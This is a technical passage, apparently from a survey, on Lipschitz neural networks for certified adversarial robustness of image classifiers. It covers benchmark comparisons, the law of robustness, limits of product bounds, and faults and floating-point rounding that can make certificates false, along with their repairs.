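| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The two-billion-parameter networks had an ordinary accuracy of 57.0% for the smaller radius and 41.0% for the larger. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the BRONet trained without generated images by 3.6 points, but it leads the BRONet trained with them by only 0.5 points, and that network has less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters. The improvement at radius 1 is more convincing, although the only earlier network listed there is small.

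### Comparison with smoothing and adversarial training

Randomized smoothing also certifies Euclidean radii, so the figures are comparable at equal radius. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet classifier from 2019 reached 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Neither of the largest LipNeXt networks can exceed 41.2% at that radius, because certified accuracy never rises with the radius and never exceeds ordinary accuracy. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at this radius seven years earlier, with a much smaller network. But its certificates are probabilistic and slow to compute, while LipNeXt certifies an input with a single run of the network.

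The difference in speed matters most for tasks with large outputs. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, certify networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. They treat all the scores for all the pixels as one long vector with a known joint constant. An attacker who wants to change several pixels then has to share a single perturbation budget among them. If $R_i$ is the certified radius of pixel $i$, a perturbation of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ can change a set of pixels only if

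$$\sum_i R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2$$

over that set. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding them up from the smallest gives the largest number that could change. If every radius is 0.1, a perturbation of size 1 can change at most 100 of the million pixels in a 1,024-by-1,024 image.

Massena and colleagues compute these certificates in under 0.1 seconds per image, which they report is about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing with comparable certificates. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes the attacker can produce any change in the scores that the constant allows.

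Adversarial training gives no certificates, so comparing its robustness with that of Lipschitz networks requires running the same attack on both. Chiron and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 61.9% accuracy under attack and 87.0% without it. The most robust of their Lipschitz networks had 53.0% accuracy under attack and 76.9% without it.

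## What a small constant costs in accuracy and model size

Lipschitz networks classify fewer images correctly than ordinary networks, and the most accurate Lipschitz networks for ImageNet have billions of parameters. Some of the lost accuracy and added size may be unavoidable, either because of the data or because smooth functions need many parameters. The rest may come from training methods or loose bounds on the constant. The constant has to be small relative to the margins, because scaling down the scores shrinks both by the same factor.

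### Separated classes

Suppose inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, build an accurate and robust classifier from distances alone. Let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs of class $i$, and let $\text{dist}(x, X_i)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. The score for class $i$ is

$$F_i(x) = -\frac{\text{dist}(x, X_i)}{r}.$$

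By the triangle inequality, moving $x$ by a distance $t$ changes its distance to any set by at most $t$, so every score has a global Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$. At an input of class $c$, the score $F_c$ is 0 and every other score is at most $-2$, so the margin is at least 2. Dividing the margin by twice the largest single-class constant gives a certified radius of $r$. If two inputs of different classes are exactly $2r$ apart, no classifier can guarantee a larger radius at both.

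Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, earlier gave a similar construction for two classes. They found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are a Euclidean distance of at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. For those images, the construction gives a certified radius of 2.29, about 16 times the usual benchmark of 36/255.

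Yang and colleagues measured separation in the maximum norm. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Guaranteed radius $r$ on the training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
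| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out 3 of 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has a few similar exceptions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on such data comes from current training methods and is not inherent. SVHN leaves the least room for a classifier to be both accurate and robust, with $r$ only 1.5 times the attack size.

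### Why existence does not make learning easy

The distance-based scores require every possible image of each class. If we use only the training images, we get the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the class of the closest training image. On CIFAR-10 it classifies every training image correctly, with a certified radius of 0.106. But Huster and colleagues expect their version of this function to do poorly on new images. A test image of a dog may be 0.25 away from the nearest training image of a cat but 0.30 away from the nearest one of a dog, so the classifier gets it wrong even though the classes are separated.

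The networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 have a similar problem. The team used a ten-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by at most 0.031. To estimate the local Lipschitz constant, they searched near each test image for the largest ratio of score change to input change, then averaged these ratios. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the scores, and dropout randomly switches off units during training.

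| Training | Ordinary test accuracy | Training accuracy under attack | Test accuracy under attack | Estimated local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% | 8 |

The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.5% of the training images but 43.5% of the test images. The network is evidently large enough to be accurate and robust on the training images, but much of that robustness doesn't carry over to new ones. Dropout narrowed the gap between training and test images for TRADES from 43 to 26 points. Most of the narrowing came from lower training accuracy, although test accuracy also rose by almost 4 points.

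A small constant doesn't explain robustness on its own. The network with a gradient penalty had almost the same estimated constant as the adversarially trained one but half the accuracy under attack.

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses that the amount of training data matters. This is consistent with Lipschitz networks gaining certified accuracy when trained on extra generated images.

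### Noisy and overlapping classes

If classes overlap, accuracy and robustness can conflict whatever the training method. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave an example with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Suppose the label is 1 or $-1$, and the first feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other 784 features are Gaussian with mean 0.1 times the label and standard deviation 1. The sign of the sum of these weak features predicts the label correctly 99.7% of the time. But an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.2 can reverse the signs of their means, which lowers the accuracy to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack. Any classifier that does better than 95% without an attack must use the weak features, which makes it vulnerable to the attack.

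Yang and colleagues reply that the image datasets are separated but this distribution is not, because Gaussians are unbounded and the first feature is noisy. But a finite sample can look separated even if the classes overlap. Among 60,000 draws from the example above, the closest two with different labels would be about 3 apart in the maximum norm, 15 times the attack size. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is about whole distributions, while their measurements are of samples. People still recognise photographs after such small changes, which may be a better reason to expect no conflict for photographs.

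### Accuracy under a fixed constant

Fixing the constant at 1 does not by itself limit accuracy. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels. They also proved that a 1-Lipschitz score can represent any two-class labelling in which each class is a closed set. They attributed these networks' reputation for low accuracy to the loss's default temperature. With a suitable temperature, a small network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

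These results don't address the size of the margins, and optimizing for large margins can reduce accuracy. Béthune and colleagues define an average certificate that counts the certified radius as positive for correct predictions and negative for wrong ones. They prove that the 1-Lipschitz score with the highest average certificate can have an error rate arbitrarily close to one half, even if the classes don't overlap.

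For example, suppose ten inputs of class A and ten of class B alternate at the positions $0, 1, \dots, 19$ on a line, starting with A. All are equally likely, except that the first A is slightly more likely and the last A slightly less. The score with the highest average then falls steadily from left to right. It changes sign at most once, so it classifies at most 11 of the 20 inputs correctly. The distance-based scores classify all 20 correctly with a radius of 0.5. Their average is lower because the falling score has very large certified radii near the ends of the line.

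### The law of robustness

A small constant can also require more parameters, at least when a network fits noise in its training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider $n$ training inputs with $d$ coordinates each and labels between $-1$ and 1. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label given the input, and no function can have a lower expected squared error on new data. Suppose a function with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error of at most $\sigma^2 - \varepsilon$, so it has fitted some of the noise. With high probability, its Euclidean Lipschitz constant is then at least of order

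$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

CIFAR-10 has $n = 50{,}000$ training images and $d = 3{,}072$. For a network with $p = 1.5$ million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 10. The value falls to 1 only when $p = nd$, or about 154 million parameters. Merely fitting the labels takes roughly $n$ parameters, so fitting them smoothly takes about $d$ times as many.

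Bubeck and Sellke also describe functions that reach this bound up to logarithmic factors. With 1.5 million parameters, or 30 for each training input, such a function projects the inputs onto 30 random directions, stores the projected points, and places a bump of the right height at each. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about $\sqrt{3072/30} \approx 10$, so the bumps must be about ten times narrower, and their sides about ten times steeper, than they would be without the projection.

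### Concentration and counting

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry: a Lipschitz function is close to its average at almost every input. A distribution satisfies it with constant $c$ if every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ obeys

$$P\big(|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d t^2}{2cL^2}\right).$$

A Gaussian distribution with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate has $c = 1$, and its inputs have length about 1.

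Suppose each label is 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, whatever the input. Fix one function $f$ with constant $L$. Its average is at least 1 away from one of the two labels. For inputs with that label, $f$ gives the right value with probability at most $2\exp(-d/(2L^2))$. About $n/2$ inputs have that label, so the probability of fitting them all is at most about

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{nd}{4L^2}\right).$$

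Next, count the functions. Rounding each parameter to one of $e^{20}$ values, about 500 million, leaves $e^{20p}$ functions. The probability that any of those with constant at most $L$ fits all the labels is at most $\exp(20p - nd/(4L^2))$. This is negligible unless

$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{80p}}.$$

For an approximate fit, the proof uses the noise $z_i$, which is the label minus its expected value. If a function's training error is below the noise level, the average of $f(x_i)z_i$ must be at least $\varepsilon/4$, and the same two steps show that this is unlikely.

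With these constants, the value of 10 in the example becomes 1.1, which is lower than a simple geometric argument gives. The Gaussian inputs are about 1.41 apart, so fitting opposite labels exactly requires a constant of at least about 1.4, regardless of the number of parameters. At this sample size, the counting argument gives a stronger bound only for networks with fewer than about 960,000 parameters. The law is therefore more useful for describing scaling than for calculating bounds for a particular network.

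### What the law assumes

The theorem has four main hypotheses.

- The parameters have bounded size, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly. Otherwise no finite grid could represent the whole class. Very large bounds are allowed because the bound enters only through a logarithm.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry or come from a mixture of distributions that do. The number of distributions must be small compared with $n$.
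- The labels are noisy. If every label equals the first coordinate of the input, the function $f(x) = x_1$ fits any number of inputs with a constant of 1.
- The dimension $d$ is large compared with $L^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$. A slightly weaker version of the theorem does without this.

For a network with $D$ layers, the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$ up to logarithms. Depth has almost no effect on the bound if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. Distilling a large network into a small one does not avoid the law. If the small network's parameters are a sparse selection from the large one's, the large network's size affects the bound only logarithmically.

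### Two-layer networks with weights of any size

The law began as a conjecture by Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj about networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units. They proposed that fitting random labels requires a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{n/m}$, however large the weights. Such a network has about $md$ parameters, so the conjecture agrees with the general law.

The law of robustness can fail for three-layer networks if their weights can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a network with a single adjustable parameter that selects a function from an enormous list. For up to $2^d/100$ random inputs with random labels, some value of the parameter lets the network fit at least three quarters of the labels. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most of order $d^{3/2}$, while the law would require it to grow exponentially with $d$.

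Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved the two-layer conjecture in July 2026 for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise-linear activation, up to one logarithmic factor. The inputs must be uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions, or Gaussian. For a ReLU network with training error $\varepsilon$ below the noise level,

$$L \ge c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\log(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon)}},$$

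where $c$ and $C$ are fixed positive numbers.

The proof shows that large weights either cancel or make the function steep. A unit $\alpha\,\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - t)$, with $u$ of length 1, has its kink on the hyperplane $u \cdot x = t$. We can merge units that share a hyperplane, so $1000\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 999\,\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$. After merging, almost every point on a hyperplane lies on no other unit's hyperplane. Near such a point the other units are linear, so the slope jumps by exactly $\alpha$ as we cross the hyperplane. The slope of a function with constant $L$ lies between $-L$ and $L$, so the jump is at most $2L$. On a sphere the argument is similar, but the bound on $\alpha$ also depends on $t$.

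Kinks on different hyperplanes therefore can't cancel, however close they are. For instance, $1000\,\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1000\,\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.001)$ never exceeds 1, but its slope between the two kinks is 1,000. So a bound on the function's Lipschitz constant also bounds the merged weights, and the counting argument works even if the original weights were unbounded.

For a smooth activation $s$, which has no kinks, the difference $(s(x_1 + \eta) - s(x_1))/\eta$ can keep a bounded slope while its weights grow without limit as $\eta$ shrinks. Shmalo proves some results for general activations in very narrow networks, including the full conjecture without a logarithm for a single unit. It remains open whether the conjecture holds for smooth activations at larger widths and whether the logarithm can be removed.

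When there are about as many units as inputs, the law is tight up to the logarithm. Shmalo builds a ReLU network with $2n$ units that fits any labels between $-1$ and $1$ with a constant below 5, if the inputs lie on the sphere and no two point in similar directions.

### Other distributions and classifiers

Isoperimetry excludes distributions with heavier tails, such as the exponential tails of independent Laplace variables. Peter (2026) shows in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that exponential concentration can be enough for the law. This covers log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm, with variance at most of order $1/d$ in every direction. Earlier bounds on these distributions would weaken the law by a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, but a 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture removes this loss.

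The same law holds only for networks that are small compared with the dataset. Let $Q$ be the logarithm of the number of functions in the grid plus a term for the confidence level. Peter requires $Q \le 61n$. For larger $Q$, the guaranteed constant falls like $\sqrt d\, n/Q$, and for some log-concave distributions this loss actually occurs once $Q$ is far above $n$. With $e^{20}$ values per parameter, the 1.5-million-parameter example has $Q = 600n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the weaker bound reaches 1 at $n\sqrt d$ parameters (2.8 million) instead of 154 million. The claim that smoothness requires $d$ times as many parameters therefore depends on how the inputs are distributed.

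*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) uses a weaker assumption, that the distribution is bounded, and proves a bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the original law's factor $d$. It also proves a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that does not depend on the number of parameters. For the CIFAR-10 numbers, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004.

The original law is about a score's Lipschitz constant, which can change without affecting any prediction. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace it with the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. They consider a finite set of two-class classifiers and let $p$ be the logarithm of its size, which must be at least $n$. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, and the best classifier in the set must have an error rate $R^*$ of at least $\varepsilon$ on new data. With high probability, any classifier with a training error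 of at most $R^* - \varepsilon$ then has an expected distance of at most order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

unless that is smaller than a term of order $1/\sqrt d$, which then takes its place. A large expected distance again requires $p$ of order $nd$. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance increased with network width, as did test accuracy. von Berg and colleagues also extend the law to continuous parameters by using score margins.

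### What the law implies for practice

The universal law of robustness applies only to networks that fit noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid it. The law's bound is also weaker for datasets with few wrong labels. For these, Bubeck and Sellke suggest treating the hardest few per cent of images as the noise, but the theorem does not justify this interpretation.

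The Gaussian inputs in the theorem have length about 1. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, we have to divide CIFAR-10 images by about 14 to match that scale. A two-class score of 1 or $-1$ with a Lipschitz constant of 10 then certifies a radius of 0.1, or 1.4 in the original units, which is ten times the benchmark radius of 36/255. The comparison is rough because images aren't Gaussian, but the law doesn't seem to explain why networks with a few million parameters do poorly at such small radii.

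Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained adversarially on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the images have an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet, more than any Lipschitz network discussed so far has. Bubeck and Sellke call these estimates highly speculative, and the tenfold range for the dimension makes them hard to test.

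Having enough parameters does not make a network robust. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-feature models, which train only the output layer. In the setting they study, these models are not robust, however many parameters they have.

A small constant doesn't ensure accuracy on new data either. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove that if a function has mean squared training error $E$ and constant $L$, its training error under perturbations of length up to $\rho$ is at most

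$$\left(\sqrt E + L\rho\right)^2.$$

Shmalo's network of $2n$ units fits random labels exactly with $L < 5$. Its training error remains below 0.25 under perturbations of length 0.1 that stay on the sphere. But when the labels are coin flips between 1 and $-1$, the network has only memorised noise, and its expected squared error on new inputs is at least 1.

### Limits of the product bound

Other objections to Lipschitz methods concern how they bound the constant. Huster and colleagues penalised the product bound in ReLU networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Beyond a certain strength, the penalty lowered accuracy without enlarging the certified region. This pattern also appeared on the training images, so they attributed it to underfitting rather than poor generalisation.

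They explain this with a theorem that limits how much a ReLU network's slope can vary. Let $k$ be the network's product bound in the maximum norm. Along any line traversed at unit speed in that norm, the absolute changes in the output's slope plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends add up to at most $2k$.

For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 and the end slopes add another 2, for a total of 4, so $k$ must be at least 2 although the true constant is 1. For a zigzag with slopes of 1 and $-1$ and 99 corners, the total is 200. Its true constant is also 1, but the product bound is at least 100, so the certified radius is at least 100 times smaller than the radius computed from the true constant.

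Huster and colleagues' proof of this limit covers only the maximum norm. Their extension to the Euclidean norm assumes that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm operator norm, but the column $(1,1)$ has a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$ and a maximum-norm operator norm of 1.

Béthune and colleagues object to the claim that Lipschitz methods have "representational limitations", correctly pointing out that dividing any network by its constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. But this doesn't improve the certificate, because dividing the zigzag network by its product bound of 100 also divides its margins by 100. Huster and colleagues themselves attribute the problem to the bounding method and call for networks that can represent any Lipschitz function with a tight bound. GroupSort networks came close to that a year later.

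Critics of global Lipschitz constants also point out that these bounds are extremely large for ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues reply that GloRo training discourages unnecessary steepness.

### The maximum norm

In the maximum norm, replacing ReLU with another function of a single number does not help. Zhang and colleagues show that networks can't certify some very simple classifiers beyond a tiny radius if the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 1 and each activation is a 1-Lipschitz function of one number.

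The logical OR of $d$ inputs, each 0 or 1, is 0 for the all-zero input and 1 for the $d$ inputs that contain a single 1. Any two of these points are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, so the separation argument allows a certified radius of $1/2$. The score $\max_i x_i - \frac12$ achieves this radius.

Comparing the all-zero input with each of the $d$ inputs that contain a single 1 shows why the restricted networks do much worse.

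1. Switching on input $i$ changes a first-layer unit by at most its weight $|w_i|$. The absolute weights add up to at most 1, so the average change over the $d$ switches is at most $1/d$.
2. A unit in the next layer combines such changes with absolute weights that also add up to at most 1, so its average change is at most $1/d$ too. The same holds in every later layer.
3. At least one switch therefore changes the final score by $1/d$ or less. The score has to be negative before that switch and positive after it, so one of the two values is within $1/(2d)$ of zero.

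No such network can certify a radius above $1/(2d)$ at all these points. For 784 pixels this is about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness level. Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit, on suitable datasets, for every non-constant logical function that ignores the order of its inputs. They also prove that these networks have a worst-case error of at least $\frac12 - \frac1{2d}$ when approximating the maximum of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1. This is at most $\frac1{2d}$ better than always answering $\frac12$, which has a worst-case error of $\frac12$.

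Sorting avoids the limit because the maximum can change by as much as any one input changes. But Zhang and colleagues prove that, for networks that sort values in pairs, the depth needed to represent some logical functions must grow in proportion to $d$. Networks whose units compute $\|x - w\|_\infty$, the maximum-norm distance to a learned point, can represent any logical function with only two layers.

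Using Euclidean certificates to guarantee robustness to per-pixel perturbations also requires a large radius. A perturbation of 8/255 per pixel, the usual attack size for CIFAR-10, can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a Euclidean certificate must reach that far to cover every such attack. This is below the 2.29 that the separation of the classes allows for 95% of the images, but four times the largest radius in the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison. Randomized smoothing has a similar difficulty, because the maximum-norm radius it can usefully certify shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension.

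## Checking a certificate before relying on it

A certified radius depends on a norm, an input scale, a bound on the Lipschitz constant, a program and the arithmetic the program uses. A mistake in any of these can make the radius wrong even when the theorem behind it is correct. The first checks below need only a careful reading of the method. The last is an attack on the model, which can refute a certificate but cannot confirm one.

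### Norm and units

A certificate in one norm implies certificates in the others. For a certified radius $R$ and an input of $d$ numbers, the norms alone guarantee these radii:

| Norm of the certificate | 1-norm radius | Euclidean radius | Maximum-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | $R$ | $R/\sqrt d$ | $R/d$ |
| Euclidean | $R$ | $R$ | $R/\sqrt d$ |
| Maximum norm | $R$ | $R$ | $R$ |

For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so the usual Euclidean radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to about 0.65/255 per colour value in the maximum norm. Brightening the whole image by one level out of 255 exceeds that limit.

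A certified radius depends on the scale of the inputs. Many programs subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$ before passing the image to the network. If the network has constant $L$ for the standardised inputs, the complete system has constant $L/\sigma$ for the original pixels. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the constant is four times larger, so a radius of 0.5 in standardised units is 0.125 in pixel units.

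If each colour channel has its own standard deviation, dividing the Lipschitz constant by the smallest one gives a safe constant. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026), a study of classifiers for financial images, allows standard deviations as small as $10^{-6}$, so standardising a nearly constant channel could multiply the Lipschitz constant by a million. The study defines its attack limit on the raw pixels and converts it for the standardised inputs.

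The same correction applies when a certificate covers a network's internal features instead of its input. *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) applies randomized smoothing to the output of an encoder, the first part of the network. If the encoder has Lipschitz constant $L$, a certified radius of $R$ around the features guarantees only a radius of $R/L$ around the input.

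Standardised units can still make sense for tables of measurements whose columns have different physical units. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies a classifier of particle collisions at radius 0.1 after scaling each of its 28 features to standard deviation 1. A perturbation within that radius can change one feature by up to a tenth of a standard deviation, or several features by smaller amounts.

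### Errors that make the constant too small

An underestimate of the Lipschitz constant makes the certified radius too large, so every number used in the certificate should be checked for the direction of its error when the computation stops early or leaves something out. Power iteration and sampled gradients give values that are too low in these cases, which can make the radius too large. Gram iteration gives values that are too high, which only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

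The norm of the filter matrix can underestimate a convolutional layer's Lipschitz constant by a factor of up to $k$. This is because a $k$-by-$k$ filter can use each input pixel in up to $k^2$ positions, as *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) points out. For example, a 3-by-3 filter with every weight equal to $1/3$ has norm 1, but it triples the brightness of a uniform image away from the edges. With ten such layers, a certificate that assumed a constant of 1 for each could overstate the radius by a factor of $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

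A quick test is to search the region for a point where the gradient of the score difference has a dual norm larger than the claimed Lipschitz constant. If the gradient is computed correctly, finding such a point shows that the constant is wrong.

### Faults in the code

A correct method can still be implemented incorrectly. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports three faults in the published code for GloRo, the training method of Leino and colleagues.

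The first fault was in power iteration. To avoid dividing by zero, the program rescaled the vector by its length plus $10^{-9}$. This makes little difference for ordinary weights, but for small ones the added number can be larger than the length, and the vector shrinks in every round. For a layer with a single weight of $10^{-5}$, and therefore a norm of $10^{-5}$, the program returned $9.43 \times 10^{-6}$.

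To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. Because there are ReLUs between the two layers, this leaves the scores and the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. But the GloRo code computed a much smaller constant and reported 98.42% certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified test images.

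The second fault was that the program left out every class tied for the highest score when it computed the score of GloRo's extra "not certified" class. It should have left out only the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no other class remained for comparison, and the program certified the prediction at any radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, where no positive radius is correct. An attacker who knows the weights can use gradient descent to look for such an input.

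The third fault was numerical underflow. With weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the smallest normal 32-bit number, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly zero and certified every prediction at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The tool verified that whenever the program certifies a prediction, the prediction is robust according to a formal definition. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and bounds each layer's norm by Gram iteration. Its square roots are also safe if the program stops early. To approximate $\sqrt a$, it repeatedly replaces a guess $r$ with

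$$\frac12\left(r + \frac{a}{r}\right),$$

which is never below $\sqrt a$ for positive $r$. For the network with tiny weights, it returned a constant of $7.3 \times 10^{-12}$. The true value is around $10^{-38}$, so the bound is extremely loose, but it is safe.

On networks that nobody had manipulated, the verified program gave almost the same results as the original code. Its certified robust accuracy was 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, which were 0.01 and 0.22 percentage points lower than the original code's. The faults therefore matter most when someone else supplies the model or the inputs. Using exact fractions made the bounds slow to compute. Those for CIFAR-10 took 19 hours, although certifying each prediction afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The program also handles only dense ReLU networks without biases, and its proof assumes a few standard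 facts about matrices.

Someone who can't verify a whole certification program can still test it on cases with known answers. The exact radius can be calculated for a linear classifier, and an input with tied scores should get no certificate. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant should leave the product bound unchanged.

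### Rounding in the network and the certifier

The Dafny proof treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of nearly every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, each rounding can change a number by up to one part in 17 million. The computed scores can therefore jump by a small fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, and no useful Lipschitz constant bounds these jumps. Rounding in the certifier is a separate problem, which exact fractions solve. According to Murray, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* found adversarial examples in the extra distance that certifier rounding had added to certified radii.

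Lipschitz bounds are usually loose, so one might expect the slack to absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray tested this on the verified certifier. One search moved from a test image to the decision boundary and looked for certified points just beside it. It found false certificates for all three image models in the study, at radii that depended on the precision:

| Arithmetic | Radii of the false certificates |
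|---|---|
| 64-bit | $10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 32-bit | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 16-bit | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |

Even the 16-bit radii are far below the standard ones. A second search, at standard radii, found no ordinary 8-bit images that refuted the certificates of test images for the three networks as trained.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes almost cancel, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.02 to a million and then subtracting the million gives 0. The rounding errors in the scores grew by about six orders of magnitude.

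The modified network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, the search found an image within that distance that the network classified differently when run in float32. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

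### A condition that allows for rounding

Murray's repair keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a bound on the rounding errors. Let $m_j$ be the exact lead of the predicted class over class $j$, with Lipschitz constant $L_j$, and let $\hat m_j$ be the lead between the computed scores. Suppose rounding changes the lead by at most $E_x$ at the input $x$ and by at most $E_{\text{ball}}$ anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$. For any $x'$ in that ball,

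$$\hat m_j(x') \ge m_j(x') - E_{\text{ball}} \ge m_j(x) - L_j\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}} \ge \hat m_j(x) - E_x - L_j\varepsilon - E_{\text{ball}}.$$

The prediction is therefore safe if the last expression is positive for every rival class.

To bound the errors, Murray follows them through the network. Let $r_k$ bound the length of layer $k$'s output over the whole ball, and let $D_k$ bound the distance between the exact and the computed output. For a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs, weights $W_k$ and bias $b_k$,

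$$r_k = \|W_k\|_2\, r_{k-1} + \|b_k\|_2,$$

$$D_k \approx \|W_k\|_2\, D_{k-1} + (n+1)\,u\,\big\|\,|W_k|\,\big\|_2\, r_{k-1} + u\,\|b_k\|_2.$$

Here $u$ is the largest relative rounding error, $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers, and $|W_k|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The exact formula has further small terms, and the program must also prove that no number grows too large to store. The first term of $D_k$ carries earlier errors forward, and the other two add the layer's own rounding errors. A bias of one million makes $r_k$ very large, which raises the error bound in the next layer, so the corrected certifier certified none of the test images on which the search had refuted the original certificates.

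The correction also rejects some valid certificates. The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified in 32-bit arithmetic, including those the network misclassifies. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured differences and output lengths to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST contains handwritten characters, and HIGGS is the particle-collision dataset.

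| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Corrected | Corrected, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
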